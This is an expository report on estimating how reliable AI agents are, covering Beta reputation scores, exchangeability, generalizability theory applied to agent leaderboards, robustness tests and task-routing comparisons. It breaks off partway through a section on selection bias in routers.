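# Estimating the reliability of AI agents whose competence varies by task and context

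## What a single reliability score assumes

An AI agent is a program that accepts a task in ordinary language, such as repairing a bug, and works through the steps on its own. It combines a *model*, the language model that produces its text and decisions, with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. In this report, an *agent* is a particular combination of model, scaffold, tools and standing instructions, as someone uses it, so one model in two scaffolds makes two agents.

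AI agents now hand work to other agents as well as receiving it from people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the choices open to an agent with a task: do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, pass it to another agent that has already earned some trust, or try a newcomer. To choose well, the agent needs to estimate how likely each candidate is to succeed. Tomašev et al. use the term *trust calibration* for matching the trust placed in an agent to what it can actually do. Underestimating a capable agent leaves it idle, while overestimating an agent sends the task to one that will probably fail, which matters most when nobody can undo the result, such as a deleted database or a sent email.

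*Reliability* is the probability that a given agent succeeds at a task from a stated set of tasks and conditions. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so people estimate it from records of *trials*. A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task, with a recorded outcome. Each attempt counts separately because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single benchmark run cannot distinguish an agent that passes once in five tries from one that passes every time.

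Most trust models choose the agent with the highest reputation for the given type of task, a rule that Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, describes as a general consensus in the field. In practice, systems often ignore the type of task. According to Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, the dominant approach on platforms that offer language-model agents as services is still to give each agent one global score.

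### Counting successes and failures

The standard way to compute such a score comes from early research on online marketplaces. Before any trials, it usually treats every value of the agent's unknown success rate, θ, between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) uses this assumption to represent ignorance between strangers who have no acquaintance in common.

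The Beta distributions are a family of curves over the interval from 0 to 1. The height of Beta(a, b) at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), so the flat starting point is Beta(1, 1). Suppose the agent succeeds with the same probability θ on every trial. A particular record of s successes and f failures then has probability θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting curve, the exponents add, and the result is another member of the family:

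Beta(1, 1) → Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

This is the *Beta posterior*, the probability distribution over the unknown success rate after counting successes and failures. For any Beta(a, b),

mean = a / (a + b)

variance = ab / [(a + b)² (a + b + 1)]

After s successes and f failures, the mean of the beta distribution is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), which is also the probability that the next trial succeeds. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which gave the method its usual name, illustrates it with seven good outcomes and one bad one. That record gives Beta(8, 2) and a score of 0.8.

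A coding agent that succeeded in 84 of 100 past trials has the posterior Beta(85, 17). Its mean is 85/102, or 0.833. Its variance is (85 × 17) / (102² × 103), about 0.00135, so its standard deviation is about 0.037. Roughly 95% of the probability lies between 0.76 and 0.90. For most purposes, the agent's reliability looks well measured.

The method lasted because it is simple to use and its standard deviation shows how uncertain a score based on a short record is. Learning from new evidence only requires adding to the counts, and records from several sources can be added together too, provided no evidence is counted twice. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to language-model agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly. The language model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes a Beta mean from the counts. *MiniRep*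 (2026) reports that several platforms and projects now compute reputation scores or trust metrics for language-model agents.

### Exchangeability

The derivation above assumes "the same probability θ on every trial", and nearly all the problems that can arise with the score come from that assumption. In the general Bayesian trust model described in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018), the success rate may change from one time step to the next, and the Beta count is the special case in which it never changes. Mui and his co-authors make a related assumption, that encounters between two agents are independent, but concede in a footnote that this is unrealistic when the same pair meets repeatedly.

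A weaker condition is enough to justify the count. Trials are *exchangeable* if reordering them would not change what we learn from them. The Beta calculation uses only the totals s and f, so a record with all its failures at the start yields the same posterior as one with all its failures at the end. *Six Statistical Senses* (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable trials. If an endless sequence of success/failure trials is exchangeable, it behaves exactly as if there were a fixed but unknown rate θ, with the trials independent given θ. That θ is the long-run frequency of success in the sequence. Choosing a Beta curve to describe the uncertainty about θ gives the count.

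Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, insist that exchangeability in de Finetti's use is a statement about the observer's information, rather than a fact about what is observed, which here is the agent. Their example is an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. The proportion is fixed, and no random process set it. The draws are exchangeable because the observer sees nothing in their order that would help predict the next one.

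The coding agent shows what hangs on this. Its 100 trials were of two kinds: 90 short code edits, of which it completed 81, and 10 long debugging jobs, of which it completed 3. Imagine an observer who sees only a stream of passes and fails, with the two kinds of work shuffled together in a steady proportion of nine to one. For that observer the trials are exchangeable and the score is sound. It estimates the success rate on the past mix of tasks, which the record puts at

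0.9 × (81/90) + 0.1 × (3/10) = 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84

and the flat starting point pulls this down slightly to 0.833. Someone deciding whether to keep the agent for another month of the same work could use the number as it stands.

A delegator about to assign a particular task, however, can read it first. If it is plainly a long debugging job, the next trial is no longer interchangeable with the previous hundred, even though the agent has not changed. *Context* means whatever is known before a trial and may change the chance of success, such as the task type, its difficulty, the prompt and the tools. Craiu and his co-authors make a related point about forecasting in general: people who treat the future as exchangeable with the past can reasonably mean only that the *unexplained* part of the future will resemble the unexplained part of the past, after they have used the characteristics they do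 know. A single reliability score does not take those known characteristics into account.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose the next tasks are all long debugging jobs, and the agent's true success rate on them is 0.3. Three successes in ten trials suggest a rate like that but don't establish it. The score is still 0.833, which is too high by 0.533, or more than 14 posterior standard deviations. Over the next 20 jobs, a delegator relying on the score would expect about 17 successes but would get 6 on average.

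The natural reaction to a bad estimate is to collect more data. Here that makes matters worse, if the data come from the old mix. Under mild conditions, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, exchangeability makes the posterior gather ever more tightly around the observed frequency as the sample grows. That is a welcome property when the future resembles the sample. For the debugging jobs it means growing certainty about the wrong quantity:

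| Past trials, 84% successful | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.3, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.833 | 0.037 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.839 | 0.012 | 46.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.840 | 0.0037 | 147 |

Rules for deciding when a record is long enough do not detect the problem either. Mui and his co-authors use a standard probability bound to calculate how many encounters are needed before an estimate counts as reliable. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, their formula gives 738 trials. A delegator could run all 738 on the old mix of tasks, meet the criterion, and still be wrong about debugging by more than 0.5. The bound limits only sampling error, which is a tiny part of the error here. After the original 100 trials, the squared gap between the score and the true debugging rate is already about 200 times the posterior variance.

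Adding every debugging result to the count would eventually correct the score, but slowly. Starting from Beta(85, 17) and adding trials that succeed 30% of the time, it takes about 170 debugging jobs, some 119 of them failures, to bring the score down to 0.5. Starting from the record of 1,000 trials, it takes about 1,700. The longer record makes the agent look well measured, but it also slows the correction. Jøsang and Ismail's *forgetting factor* shortens the delay by multiplying old evidence by a number below one each time new evidence arrives. But it discounts evidence by age, while the problem here is the kind of task. If edits and debugging jobs keep arriving in alternate batches, the score rises and falls with the latest batch and is wrong at each switch.

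The error also distorts comparisons between agents. A rival that succeeds at 70% of both kinds of task would rank below the first agent on a single score, at about 0.7 to 0.833. The first agent would then receive the debugging jobs, even though the rival would have succeeded at them more than twice as often. On short edits, the single score understates the first agent's 90% record, so a delegator might pass it over for another rival that succeeds at 87% of both kinds of task. Xia and Wang describe this as a statistical trade-off in which pooling everything into one score gives an estimate with low variance but introduces bias whenever agents specialise.

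### Context in earlier research on trust

Jøsang and Ismail, who built one of the first trust models, described a similar problem in their paper. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up partly by rating each other and partly through earlier honest sales. The sellers were committing fraud, whereas the coding agent merely has a weakness, but in both cases a good record from one sort of transaction carried over to a very different one. Jøsang and Ismail suggested giving more weight to feedback from high-value transactions, so that many trivial sales could not dominate a rating. This changes the mix of transactions that the score describes but still produces a single score.

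In the same year, Mui and his co-authors listed as one weakness of existing work that its models treated trust and reputation as the same across contexts. Their own notation includes the context, so that an agent has a reputation *for* something. Yu treats trust as a three-part relation, "Alice trusts Bob to do X", and notes that Alice may trust Bob to repair her computer but not her car, however well he means. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a mechanic whom you may trust with your car but would not let perform heart surgery on you. It also describes a case closer to the coding agent, in which a military analyst relies on a sensor with a history of failures and knows that they usually follow sandstorms. If there has just been a sandstorm, the sensor's overall record is a poor guide to whether its current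 reading is correct.

Cerutti and his co-authors report that the common answer is to keep a separate rating for each context. This replaces the statistical assumption of exchangeability with *partial exchangeability*, under which the order of trials within each population doesn't matter, but the observer tracks which population each trial came from. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) describes full exchangeability as the degenerate case in which the observer discards the population labels. The single score fits that description. Xia and Wang arrange the evidence as a grid of agents against skills and call each entry a cell. More generally, a *cell* is one combination of agent and context for which someone keeps a separate estimate.

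Separate ratings handle the debugging jobs once there are enough of them to count, but they fail when the context is new. If a user asks the coding agent to migrate a database, which it has never attempted, it has no record for that work. The estimate falls back to Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, the same as for a stranger. This ignores a hundred trials of programming work, which cannot be right either. Cerutti and his co-authors judge that computing trust in a new context this way is difficult, if not impossible. They assume that some measure of similarity between contexts is available and use it to decide how far to rely on the old rating. They leave to future work how to derive that reliance from an actual context. Mui and his co-authors had also left estimation across contexts open eleven years earlier.

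Language-model agents make the old problem more pressing. Their work is so varied and open-ended that they constantly encounter new contexts, and their success can depend on the prompt and the tools as well as the kind of task. The model behind an agent can also change without notice, so even two trials of the same task under the same product name may not test the same agent.

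## Deciding what is being scored

The coding agent's 84 successes in 100 trials could describe the language model, the model inside one particular scaffold, or the whole agent under the conditions of those trials. If they describe the model, the success rate should stay about the same when the model is moved to new software. If they describe the whole agent, they may be of little use in predicting how the same model will perform in a new scaffold. The counts are consistent with all three readings, so the delegator has to choose one before using them.

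*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, makes that choice explicit. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the marker. Anyone applying the theory first names the *object of measurement*, which is what the score is meant to distinguish, in this case pupils. The other things that vary, questions and markers, are *facets*. They then state the range of questions and markers over which the mark should hold.

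When someone is about to hand over a task, the object being scored is usually the agent exactly as they will use it. The range might be bug reports from their own company, worded by their own staff, with half an hour allowed for each. When someone is choosing a model to build new software on, the object is the model, and scoring it is much harder because the range has to include scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

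### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a tester runs two models, P and Q, in two scaffolds, X and Y, on the same large set of tasks. The success rates in this made-up example are:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Model Q | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The *main effect* of a model or scaffold is its average minus the overall average. Scaffold X has a main effect of +5 points and scaffold Y has one of −5, while both models have a main effect of zero. If the effects added up, model P in scaffold X would succeed on 65 + 0 + 5 = 70% of tasks, but it actually succeeds on 80%. The extra 10 points are an *interaction*, meaning that P does better in X than we would expect from their separate averages.

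Model P in scaffold X is clearly the best of the four agents, but the two models tie when compared across both scaffolds. Testing them on another 10,000 tasks in the same two scaffolds would only confirm the tie, and breaking it would require more scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the fit between a model and a scaffold as signal when the aim is to pick a system to deploy, and as error when the aim is to rank models.

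With dozens of models and scaffolds, *variance decomposition* is more useful than a list of every effect, which would be unreadable and mostly noise. It estimates how much each kind of effect varies, giving one variance for the main effects of models, one for scaffolds, one for tasks, and one for each kind of interaction.

### The reliability coefficient

Generalizability theory condenses these variances into a ratio:

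reliability coefficient = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

The signal is the real difference between the objects, and the error is everything else that could change their scores or their order. A coefficient near 1 means that another tester, drawing different conditions from the same range, would find much the same order, and one near 0 means they would not. Despite its name, the coefficient does not measure how often an agent succeeds, so an agent that fails nine times in ten can still have a perfectly reproducible score.

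For ranking models that all take the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues use this version, where V stands for a variance:

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

The last term covers the remaining variation, including chance differences between runs. The main effects of tasks and scaffolds don't appear because a hard task or a poor scaffold lowers every model's score equally and doesn't change their ranking.

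The important detail is which number divides which variance. Suppose V(model) is 1, both interactions have a variance of 2, and the rest is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the coefficient is

1 / (1 + 0.04 + 1 + 0.033) = 0.48

Nearly all the error comes from the third term in the denominator, which adding tasks does not reduce. An unlimited number of tasks would eliminate the other two error terms but raise the coefficient only to 0.50. Running the same 50 tasks in ten scaffolds would raise it to 0.80.

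When the object is the complete system, meaning one model in one scaffold, the scaffold's main effect and its interaction with the model move over to the signal side:

signal = V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold)

error = [V(model × task) + V(scaffold × task) + V(rest)] / t

Now every part of the error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If V(scaffold) is 1 and V(scaffold × task) is 2, the same 50 tasks give a coefficient of 4 / (4 + 0.146), or 0.96. The same trials therefore support a confident ranking of systems but only a poor one of models.

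### What leaderboards can rank

Real leaderboards behave much like this example. Hardy and colleagues used 22 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a set way. Their main analysis covers nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project at Princeton. It uses 29,923 pass/fail runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on 1,117 tasks. As a check, they used the other 13 benchmarks, which come from the Harbor Index, a collection of hard agent tasks. A model at two reasoning-effort settings counts as two models.

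The analysis uses a Bayesian logistic mixed model of the *log-odds* of success, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero when the chance p is 50%. The log-odds for any run is the sum of an overall average and separate contributions from the task, the model, the scaffold and their pairings. The Bayesian approach matters because most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from the leaderboard. It gives each variance a range of plausible values and carries that uncertainty through to the coefficients, which the table reports as medians.

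| Benchmark | Ranking fixed systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (everyday web research) | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
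| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (repairing real software) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Every benchmark ranks fixed systems well, but the coefficients for the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding any number of tasks of the same kind would raise them by at most 0.097, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. The model-by-scaffold variance, divided by the number of scaffolds, stays in the formula's denominator however many tasks the testers add.

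Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two randomly chosen scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranges from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. So a delegator who wants an agent to operate websites has very little reason to expect a leaderboard's top model to still rank first in their own scaffold.

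The coefficients are rough estimates, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds from which to estimate a variance, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The coefficients also depend on which models are compared. Today's leading models are close in ability, which makes V(model) small, and the same benchmarks would rank a more varied set of models more reliably.

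One of the three τ-bench scaffolds in the data is also suspect. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the project removed its few-shot scaffold from the leaderboard in December 2025 because a demonstration file contained examples from the test itself. Leaked answers show up as a scaffold effect, so the τ-bench row, which has the largest gain from extra tasks, is the least trustworthy. The broader conclusion looks sturdier, since Hardy and colleagues left out each pairing of benchmark and scaffold in turn, and the variance shares for models and their interactions stayed small each time.

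The same reasoning suggests a cheaper design for ranking models across many kinds of work. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for roughly $8,100, while the full set costs more than $47,000. The resulting model rankings also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did, although each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models. This design would not suit a delegator who only assigns debugging jobs, because most of the tasks would test other kinds of work.

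### Rankings and absolute scores

Delegators often need to know an agent's success rate as well as its rank. Suppose a failed debugging job costs four times as much as a successful one saves. Delegating the job then saves money on average only if the agent's chance of success is above 80%. If harder tasks lower every agent's success rate by 30 percentage points, the ranking stays the same, but the best agent might drop from 90% to 60%, and delegating to it would then lose money.

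The coefficient for absolute scores therefore includes as error the terms that cancel out of a ranking. For a fixed system, this adds the main effect of tasks, V(task)/t. For a model, it also adds the scaffold's main effect and its interaction with tasks.

The task term is large. In the pooled analysis by Hardy and colleagues, the difficulty of tasks within a benchmark has a standard deviation of 2.41 on the log-odds scale, against 0.78 for models. Starting from a 50% chance of success, a model one standard deviation better than average raises the chance to about 69%, while a task one standard deviation harder than average lowers it to about 8%. The average difficulty of ten tasks varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.41/√10, or 0.76, which is about the same as the standard deviation for models, so the coding agent's ten debugging jobs could easily have been unusually hard or easy.

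On all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores less reliable than rankings, and for several the coefficient stayed near zero. They offer these estimates as an illustration, from a simpler linear model, but conclude that the data contain too little signal for any reliable absolute scoring. A success rate copied from a leaderboard is therefore a weak basis for a decision that depends on a threshold. The delegator's own trials are a better basis because, for a fixed agent, every error term is divided by the number of tasks, so enough trials on the right kind of task will give a precise estimate.

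### The rest of the set-up, and luck

The leaderboard data almost never include the same agent repeating the same task, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate luck from the most specific interactions. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and repeated everything five times. The tasks were estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, recognising stretches of DNA called promoters, and predicting how RNA folds. For each task, the agent had access to a published specialist model and had to work out whether and how to use it.

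Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings:

- the information supplied, in four levels from none to a full recipe
- whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps, in three levels
- how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, in four levels
- the time limit, at 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the language model, in three sizes of Qwen3.5

That makes 432 combinations, and five runs of each on four tasks come to 8,640 runs.

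Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of an identical combination. Taken at face value, this implies a reliability coefficient of 0.46 for a single run and 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54/5), or about 0.81, for the average of five runs. If two set-ups are each tried only once, the difference between their scores is largely due to chance.

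A pass/fail record with one run per job cannot show whether an agent has some chance at every job or always solves some and never solves others. The coding agent that solved 3 of 10 debugging jobs might have a 30% chance at each one, or it might always solve those three and never solve the other seven. Three attempts at each job would raise the share solved to about 66% in the first case, provided someone can tell a good repair from a bad one, but would make no difference in the second.

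Of the five settings, the information given to the agent had the largest effect on all three tasks in the comparison, which excluded the astronomy questions. The gap between its best and worst levels was 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between identical runs. The gap between the best and worst models ranged from 0.2 times that standard deviation on redshifts to 1.3 times on RNA folding. Asking the agent to check its work had the smallest effect on all three tasks. So two users with the same model, scaffold and task can see quite different success rates because one attaches better notes.

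This order can change with the model. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit ranked first. The settings also interact. With the small and medium Qwen models, extra time let more runs finish but lowered the average score of finished runs, while with the large model it improved both.

The astronomy questions show most clearly why the score should be for the agent that will do the work, rather than for its underlying model. The language model alone answered about 97% of them correctly, and the specialist model supplied for the task answered 67%. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%, so wrapping the language model in an agent lowered its accuracy by 28 points. A delegator who relied on the language model's own score would have badly overestimated the agent.

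The experiment also shows that measured reliability depends on how success is defined. Wiedmann and colleagues give no score to runs that fail to finish in time, which is reasonable for studying the quality of finished answers, but a delegator with a deadline would count those runs as failures. On redshift estimation, 76% of runs finished, and 46% of the finished runs beat a trivial answer by a set margin, so about 35% of all runs produced something useful. The same calculation gives 89% on promoter recognition. If extra time makes more runs finish but lowers the average quality of finished answers, whether it appears to help can depend on which of the two the delegator records.

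### Rewording, faults and framing

Some conditions vary even when the delegator believes nothing has changed. People phrase the same request differently from day to day, and tools sometimes break. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for sensitivity to such changes on two benchmarks, the 165 tasks of GAIA and a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

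They use "reliability" for several properties that they distinguish from the success rate. One is the consistency of outcomes, which for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. It equals 1 when all runs end the same way and 0 when half of them succeed. Over many runs, the debugging agent with a 30% chance of solving each job would score 0.16, and the one that always solves three jobs and never the other seven would score 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure cannot replace a success rate.

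The rewording test used five versions of each instruction, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same content. *Prompt robustness* is the success rate on the reworded instructions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. It varied a good deal between models, even though most performed well with faulty tools and reformatted data.

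Later figures on Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, put the 15 agents between 0.76 and 0.96 across the two benchmarks combined. Some newer models are far less sensitive to rewording. On the airline tasks, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2* page reports a success rate of 60.3% and a prompt robustness of 0.872, which implies a success rate of about 53% on reworded requests. The *GPT-5.5* page reports 79.5% and 1.000, so rewording did not measurably lower that model's success rate.

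A ratio of this kind should be reported with the agent's baseline success rate. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* page also shows a perfect 1.000 on the airline tasks, but that 2024 model succeeds at only 20.5% of them, so it had little success to lose. With just 26 tasks, small differences between these ratios mean little, but the drop for GPT-5.2 is large enough that a delegator should check whether their own agent has the same weakness before pooling trials with different wordings.

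Agents scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on the tracker for robustness to broken tools, but the test was mild. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the test software then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault reaches the agent only if all three fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%. An agent making 20 calls would meet at least one fault in roughly a third of its runs. The scores therefore show that agents usually cope with occasional faults, but they don't measure how agents perform during a long outage.

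Faults in the scaffold can also go unnoticed for months and look like weaknesses of the model. When Princeton HAL audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that the agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because of a missing software import. It also found that the agent could get the correct answers from sources such as online copies of the benchmark. The missing import lowered the agent's score and the exposed answers could have raised it, both for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, so their comparisons between models may not hold with other scaffolds.

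Paraphrase tests reword a request without changing its meaning, so they don't show whether the stated purpose of the work affects the results. A success rate depends on an agent's willingness as well as its ability, since a model that refuses a request fails the trial however skilled it is. If the stated purpose affects that willingness, a success rate measured under one purpose can overstate performance under another. A delegator could detect this only by saving the full instructions and comparing trials with different stated purposes.

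### What to record for each trial

Most of these details cost almost nothing to save when a trial runs, and some are impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Recording a detail doesn't commit anyone to keeping a separate count for it. It only keeps that option open. What the delegator knew beforehand should stay apart from what emerged during the run, because only the former can guide the next decision to delegate. A useful record holds:

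- the task, its type, and any estimate of its difficulty from before the trial
- the full instructions, including the stated purpose of the work, and any notes or documents that came with them
- the model, its reasoning setting and, where the provider offers one, an identifier for the *snapshot*, meaning one fixed version of the model
- the scaffold and its version, the available tools, and the limits on time and spending
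- the date, and whether this was a first attempt at the task or a repeat
- whether the run finished and whether it succeeded, with the name of the *verifier*, the program, person or model that decided
- any tool faults, exposed answers or other accidents that came to light

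## Testing whether one score per agent is enough

Before giving up the single score, a delegator needs to know whether the agent's success rate really differs between kinds of task, and whether knowing the separate rates would lead them to choose a different agent. An agent's rates can differ enormously without affecting the choice. Take the coding agent's record at face value and give it two made-up rivals:

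| | Short edits | Long debugging jobs | Past mix, nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| Rival B | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Rival C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the only alternative is rival B, choosing by the single score always gives the right agent, because the coding agent is better at both kinds of work. The score would still mislead someone deciding whether to delegate at all. Because 84% is above the 80% break-even point used earlier, they would give the agent the debugging jobs as well as the edits.

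Rival C, the steady 70% agent from the first example, does change the choice. Sending it the debugging jobs raises the overall success rate from 84% to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. The gain is 40 points on debugging jobs but only 4 points overall, because debugging is a tenth of the work.

### One rate or two

The coding agent completed 81 of 90 edits and 3 of 10 debugging jobs. One hypothesis is that a single success rate produced all 100 results, and the other is that each kind of task has its own rate. A standard way to compare them is by their *marginal likelihoods*. A marginal likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the record, averaged over every value the unknown rates might take. With the flat starting point from earlier, the calculation is short:

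one rate: ∫ θ^84 (1−θ)^16 dθ = 84! × 16! / 101! ≈ 7.4 × 10^−21

two rates: (81! × 9! / 91!) × (3! × 7! / 11!) ≈ 1.18 × 10^−17

Both numbers are tiny because each is the probability of one exact sequence of 100 results. Only their ratio matters, and the sequence is about 1,600 times as probable with two rates as with one.

The averaging penalises the two-rate hypothesis for its flexibility. The best-fitting pair of rates, 0.9 and 0.3, makes the record about 5,400 times as probable as the best-fitting single rate, 0.84. The ratio of marginal likelihoods is lower because the two-rate hypothesis also spreads its probability over many pairs that fit badly. When the observed success rates are closer together, this penalty can outweigh the better fit. If the agent had completed 8 of the 10 debugging jobs, the same calculation would favour a single rate by about 2 to 1.

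The exact ratio depends on the starting assumptions. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander and Huth, 2021) reanalysed 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with two popular Bayesian tests of whether two proportions are equal. The tests sometimes led to markedly different conclusions, especially when the proportions were very high or very low. One test puts separate priors on the two rates, as above. The other uses log-odds, which makes the two rates dependent in the prior, and Dablander and Huth recommend it as the default. For the coding agent, a version with standard normal priors on the average log-odds and on the difference between them gives a ratio of roughly 400 to 1, so the conclusion doesn't change.

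A permutation test, which needs no prior, supports the same conclusion. If the 16 failures were shuffled at random among the 100 trials, seven or more would land on the ten debugging jobs about once in 15,000 shuffles. Both calculations assume that the delegator chose the split between edits and debugging before looking at the results, and that the trials are independent. If all ten debugging jobs came from one awkward codebase, they would provide less evidence than ten independent trials.

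### Whether the choice would change

Suppose rival C has attempted ten debugging jobs and completed seven. Starting from a uniform prior on each agent's success rate, the probability that C is better than the coding agent at debugging is about 96%. Other things being equal, that is enough to give C the next debugging job, but even with a 40-point lead there is a 4% chance that the switch is a mistake. Records long enough to show easily that one agent's competence varies by task may be too short to show which of two agents is better at a particular kind of work.

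In some pools, agents rank in nearly the same order on different kinds of task. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 480 network-configuration tasks, with each model's extended reasoning switched on and off. Across 16 subcategories of task, the median rank correlation between the subcategory's ranking of these eight settings and the overall ranking was 0.928, where 1 means an identical order. Success was much less uniform, and results could differ even between versions of the same task that changed only details such as addresses.

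A single score would therefore rank these settings fairly well, but it wouldn't help an operator much in deciding whether to trust one with a particular job. As with the leaderboards, though, these settings are easy to rank because their overall pass rates vary widely, from 5% to 85%. A correlation over eight settings also doesn't measure how often the top-ranked setting changes, which is what matters to someone who will use only one.

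### The Conditional Information Value Test

Xia and Wang propose a test aimed directly at the choice of agent. It needs only a log of past results, so it costs nothing to run. The test compares three *routers*, which are rules for assigning tasks to agents:

- The global router sends every task to the agent with the best overall average.
- The skill router sends each task to the agent with the best average on that skill.
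- The oracle router sends each task to whichever agent did best on that very task, which nobody could know beforehand.

The value V of a router is the average result of the agents it chose. Two differences then summarise the log:

skill gap = V(skill) − V(global)

oracle gap = V(oracle) − V(global)

Xia and Wang label a pool GREEN, meaning separate scores are worth having, if the skill gap is at least 0.03, the oracle gap is at least 0.05, and no single agent wins every skill. They describe the thresholds as judgements about how large a gain matters in practice, not tests of statistical significance.

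Xia and Wang applied the test to 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated consumer apps and a program checks the outcome. The agents combine four scaffolds with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3 70B. These models are from the 2024 generation and well behind current ones. Each agent attempted the same 168 tasks, and the researchers grouped the tasks by main app, treating each app as a skill, which gave seven skills.

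| Router | Graded score | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.743 | 0.488 | 82 |
| Skill | 0.784 | 0.542 | 91 |
| Oracle | 0.933 | 0.798 | 134 |

The skill gap is 0.041 on the graded score and 0.054 on success, and the pool is GREEN on both. The gap on success means that choosing an agent by app completed nine more tasks out of 168. A GPT-4 Turbo agent did best on phone tasks, a GPT-4o agent did best on Venmo payments, and another GPT-4o agent with a different scaffold did best on Spotify.

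Xia and Wang then repeated the test within each of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, and on 380 tasks from its harder "challenge" set:

| Tasks | Average trials per cell | Correlation between skills | Skill gap (graded score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 normal tasks | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
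| Challenge set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

On the challenge set, the gain fell below the threshold and the label became AMBER. Xia and Wang take this as evidence that the test can distinguish between pools. They argue that the correlation between skills determines the gain, and that mixing difficulty levels had averaged out some of the specialisation.

### Picking winners and scoring them on the same records

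We should expect a positive skill gap for a simpler reason. The global winner is a candidate for every skill, and another agent replaces it on a skill only if that agent did at least as well there on the same records. The skill router can therefore never look worse than the global router on those records, and any noise in them appears as a gain.

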